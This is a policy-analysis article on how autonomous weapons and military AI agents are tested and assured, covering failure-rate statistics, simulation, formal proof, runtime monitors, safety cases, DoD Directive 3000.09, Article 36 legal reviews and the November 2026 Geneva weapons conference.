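Many weapons don't need to be that reliable. If an army expects a type of drone to make 500 attacks in a war, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would result in an average of 0.5 wrong attacks. Testers could gather enough evidence to support that failure rate in 150 days, if the trials resembled the war.

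### When a trial counts

It is hard to test a weapon in the same mix of conditions it will meet in use. Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target once in 10,000 times on dry roads and once in 50 times in snow. If the testers run all 2,995 trials on dry roads, the weapon has a 74% chance of passing without an error. Their claim of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 is correct, but only for dry roads. In a winter campaign with half the encounters in snow, the weapon's failure rate is about 1 in 100.

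The trials must also be independent. If testers film 30 vehicles and take 100 frames of each, the 3,000 images are not independent, because a classifier that mislabels one unusual truck will probably mislabel it in most frames. As a test of how the classifier handles a new vehicle, this counts as about 30 trials, which is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count stopping or asking a person as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion. This standard is sensible for a weapon up to a point, but a weapon that always held fire would pass every trial. A useful test therefore has to measure missed targets as well as wrong attacks.

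Test results against a deceptive enemy also go out of date, because a test with last year's decoys gives little idea of how often the weapon will mistake next year's for real targets.

Changing the software can invalidate earlier test results. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence applies only to the exact configuration that produced it, and that engineers must document each change and retest whatever it affects. Engineers can often work out which parts of a conventional program a change affects, but retraining a neural network can alter its answer to any image. For example, training one detector on extra drone footage improved its score on aerial images but lowered its score on images taken from the ground.

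If a full test takes 150 days and the enemy changes its camouflage every month, an army has to choose between old software and software it has only partly tested. Running the new version on recordings of earlier trials is fast and catches many mistakes. But developers who use the same recordings to decide which version to keep will gradually fit the software to them, so the testers need some recordings the developers have never seen.

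Some AI systems change without an update. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, studied software agents, which plan their own steps, use other programs and may keep a memory between tasks. An agent with a week of accumulated memory is no longer quite the system that testers examined. A simple homing munition doesn't have this problem, but the software that supplies its target list might. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to search defence data continuously and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

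### Simulation

A computer running one simulated attack per second would finish 3 million in 35 days. Simulation also lets testers repeat a dangerous situation, such as a child running towards a target, without risk to anyone.

The results depend on what the simulator includes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that its programmers left out a condition, such as a kind of glare, that makes the weapon fail once in 100 attacks. The testers should then expect a failure rate of at least 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, however many simulated attacks the weapon has passed. That is 100 times the one-in-a-million rate that 3 million runs without a failure would seem to support.

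*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm built to grasp pieces of space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, covering matters such as where the gripper should make contact and how hard it should press. Some requirements that the arm seemed to meet in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical equipment, and a test bench was an inexpensive place to find this out. The case suggests that simulation of weapons is best used to search for failures and choose the most informative live trials. If simulated and live results differ, testers can't yet rely on the simulator's other results.

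### Formal proof

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no number of trials can do. Engineers write a requirement, such as "the weapon never fires when its estimated position is outside the permitted area", in precise notation, and a program checks that the weapon's code can't violate it. For such a requirement, a proof is much stronger evidence than 3 million successful trials.

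The proof applies to the *estimated* position, which jamming can make wrong. Engineers can add an assumption about the largest possible navigation error, but the proof is then valid only while the error stays within that limit.

Target recognition is harder to verify. Farrell and colleagues note that software built from explicit rules is often easier to verify than machine learning, though machine learning usually copes better with large problems. Researchers can prove some properties of a neural network, for instance that slightly changing the brightness of a particular picture won't change its label, but this doesn't show that the label is correct. They can't prove that the network labels only tanks as tanks, because nobody has written an exact definition of a tank in terms of pixels.

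One practical approach is to prove a small component correct and let it override the rest of the system. This component can be a *runtime monitor*, a separate program that checks the system against a few requirements as it runs. In the debris experiments, monitors detected the faults that researchers deliberately introduced. A weapon's monitor could block any attack outside the permitted area or after a time limit, regardless of the neural network's output. It would not correct a wrong label on an object inside the area.

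Farrell and colleagues also describe work on drones that inspect underground mines, where satellite navigation doesn't work and the radio link may fail. The engineers needed the drone to retrace its path and land safely after a failure. They combined hazard analysis, simulation and laboratory flights, and examined whether one fault could disable several safeguards. The report came out of a 2024 workshop of 30 participants, which considered the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved problem even with all these methods available.

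### Staged release and monitoring

An army can gather more realistic evidence by introducing a weapon in stages. At first the software might only propose targets while people make every decision. At 1,000 proposals a week, three weeks would provide about 3,000 trials in the places where the army means to use it. The army can then allow it to attack on its own in a small area at sea, and later somewhere busier. Captain Galluch's advice to "build a little, test a little" is similar.

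Evidence from trials is only as reliable as the checks on what each proposed target really was. An operator who trusts the weapon may approve a wrong target and record it as a success. Peacetime trials also lack an enemy who is trying to deceive the weapon.

Richard and colleagues conclude that some evidence about agents can come only from actual use, which makes the decision to field them "a continuing act". That is reasonable for software that drafts plans, because people can usually discard a bad draft, but when a weapon attacks without approval, some of the evidence consists of wrong attacks. Suppose a change in the enemy's vehicles raises the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. It would take 299 attacks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and that many attacks would produce about three failures on average.

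Monitoring also requires good records. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI failures seldom include how much the system was used, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. Two wrong attacks in 20 would call for a very different response from two in 20,000. Records are especially hard to get from a drone that has no communications link, destroys itself in the attack and leaves its wreckage behind enemy lines.

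### Written safety cases

No single method is enough, so engineers in several industries combine their evidence in a *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Richard and colleagues use the broader term "assurance case" and divide it into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them.

A claim might be that a drone leaves its permitted area on fewer than 1 in 100 flights when an enemy jams its navigation. The evidence could be 299 flights under jamming during which it stayed inside. The argument would explain why those results should apply in the war, perhaps because the testers used captured enemy jammers and the army will fly the same software. If the enemy then brings in a stronger jammer, the argument no longer holds, even though the test results are still accurate.

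Richard and colleagues think the weak point for AI agents is the argument that passing tests shows a system is reliable. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, such as that a system will repeat its behaviour and that testers can set bounds on what it might do. They found that all eight hold less well for agents. A developer can therefore carry out every required test and still have little basis for predicting what an agent will do in service.

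One proposed remedy is to make narrower claims. Current methods can't support the claim "this system is safe", but they may support "this system stays within these limits on this kind of mission, and varies by this much from run to run". Each assurance case would also state when its evidence expires and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Stated limits would have suited the Patriot missile system of 1991, whose designers assumed that it would run for only a few hours at a time. A written limit of eight hours would have been more useful to its crews than a warning about "very long run times".

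A safety case can also be completed without identifying serious dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, whose safety case had been finished the year before, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. An independent reviewer assigned to look for flaws in the argument offers some protection, if that reviewer has enough time and the authority to reject it.

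### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main U.S. rules are in the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", so testers should let the opposing side try to fool the weapon. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing.

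After a weapon's initial operational tests, the military must test changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. This applies particularly to new operating states, such as searching, tracking or holding fire. If programmers add a way for a drone to go from "lost link" to "searching for targets", the change may require new tests of the whole system. The directive also requires someone to watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing, even when the software stays the same.

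Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before operational use. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. A weapon that has already passed needs another review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially.

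The requirements have large gaps. Defensive weapons that protect bases, crewed ships or vehicles from sudden attacks are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they don't select people as targets. Phalanx and Patriot, the automatic weapons with the best-documented accidents, would probably be exempt. They still need ordinary testing, but the Army did not act on Patriot's test results.

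The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. On a plain reading, the waiver doesn't cover the separate testing rules. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers to Congress, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. AGORA, a database of AI laws, describes a version of this provision that sets a 30-day deadline and allows a classified annex, so the public might never learn which weapon had skipped the review.

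The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" and the risk of unintended engagements to be "acceptable", and it leaves the research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It would make more sense to set a maximum for each weapon than one for all of them, since a gun on an empty sea and a drone over a town do different amounts of harm when they fail. Without a maximum for each weapon, nobody can use the formula to tell whether 300 trials are enough or 300,000 are needed.

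It is also hard to judge how well the senior review works. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive was first issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August 2023, a senior official said that the process had started but wouldn't give details because they were classified.

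### The directive and the test office in 2026

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September. No new edition was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 text may still be in force, or the Pentagon may have revised it without publishing the new version.

The memorandum's stated aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial or open-source AI, as Gallego noted in his letter. An army can save months without being careless if it runs tests in parallel or reuses good recordings, but if it runs fewer than the 2,995 trials, it has to accept a weaker claim about reliability.

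CSIS instead objects that the directive defines weapons too narrowly. It wants the Pentagon to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, reviewers might examine a drone thoroughly but never look at the software that directs it.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees much of the testing, has shrunk. It reports on whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the officials who buy them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

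Testing will continue despite these cuts, because the Army, Navy and Air Force have their own testers. But under the directive, the central office approves test plans for major programs, sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service, and directs the retesting of new operating states. With half the staff, it will presumably examine fewer changes or spend less time on each, just as software updates become more frequent.

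The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027, approved on 10 June 2026, would write the directive's review process into law and make the same office responsible for checking that these weapons work against realistic enemies. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If that record also counted successful attacks, it could supply some of the data that Pan and colleagues find missing. Liang described the bill's path through Congress as uncertain, and the House committee's version left more to the Pentagon's discretion.

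### Safety and legal reviews

American weapons also go through reviews that are not specific to autonomy. Hall explains that any munition the services might use in joint operations needs a joint safety review. The initial safety work should be complete before engineers begin the detailed design for manufacture. That is a good time to require a second lock in a fuze, because the drawings are still easy to change. But it is too early to judge a neural network whose training is unfinished, so later reviews have to do most of the assessment of target recognition.

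Lawyers also review weapons. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol of 1977 requires a country that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects as the law requires. They can approve a weapon for one use and rule out another, because a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians in a town might still be lawful against ships in open water.

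Lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon depend on test results. They can't say whether a drone can distinguish an ambulance from an army truck until testers have measured how often it confuses the two in surroundings like those where the army plans to use it. Even then, the treaty sets no failure rate above which a weapon becomes unlawful, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a rate of 1 in 200 is lawful.

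No inspectors check compliance with Article 36, and countries don't have to publish their reviews. Russia is a party to the treaty and had to review the AI-guided Molniya, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before an autonomous weapon enters service. It also requires legal reviews of modifications, which matters for weapons whose software changes often.

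A legal review examines the weapon and its expected use. It wouldn't stop a commander from sending an approved drone to attack a civilian petrol station, although other rules forbid such an attack.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the parent treaty of the 1996 protocol on mines. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

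Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. On Saturday 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

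A group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to the legal news site JURIST. Governments will decide only at the end whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States had favoured voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold is more critical and thinks governments serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere.

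Løvold says the planned instrument has no clear content. The conference therefore left open whether the instrument will require a particular level of reliability, or require weapons to switch themselves off when they lose contact or run out of time.

The mine protocol's 120-day limit shows that governments can agree on such figures. A rule on self-deactivation for autonomous weapons could follow that model fairly closely, because a tester can leave munitions in a field and count how many are still live. A limit on wrong attacks would be much harder to write because the rate of such attacks changes with the place and the enemy. The rule would also have to specify the conditions in which a country must test the weapon. Countries may be reluctant to tell one another how their weapons fail.
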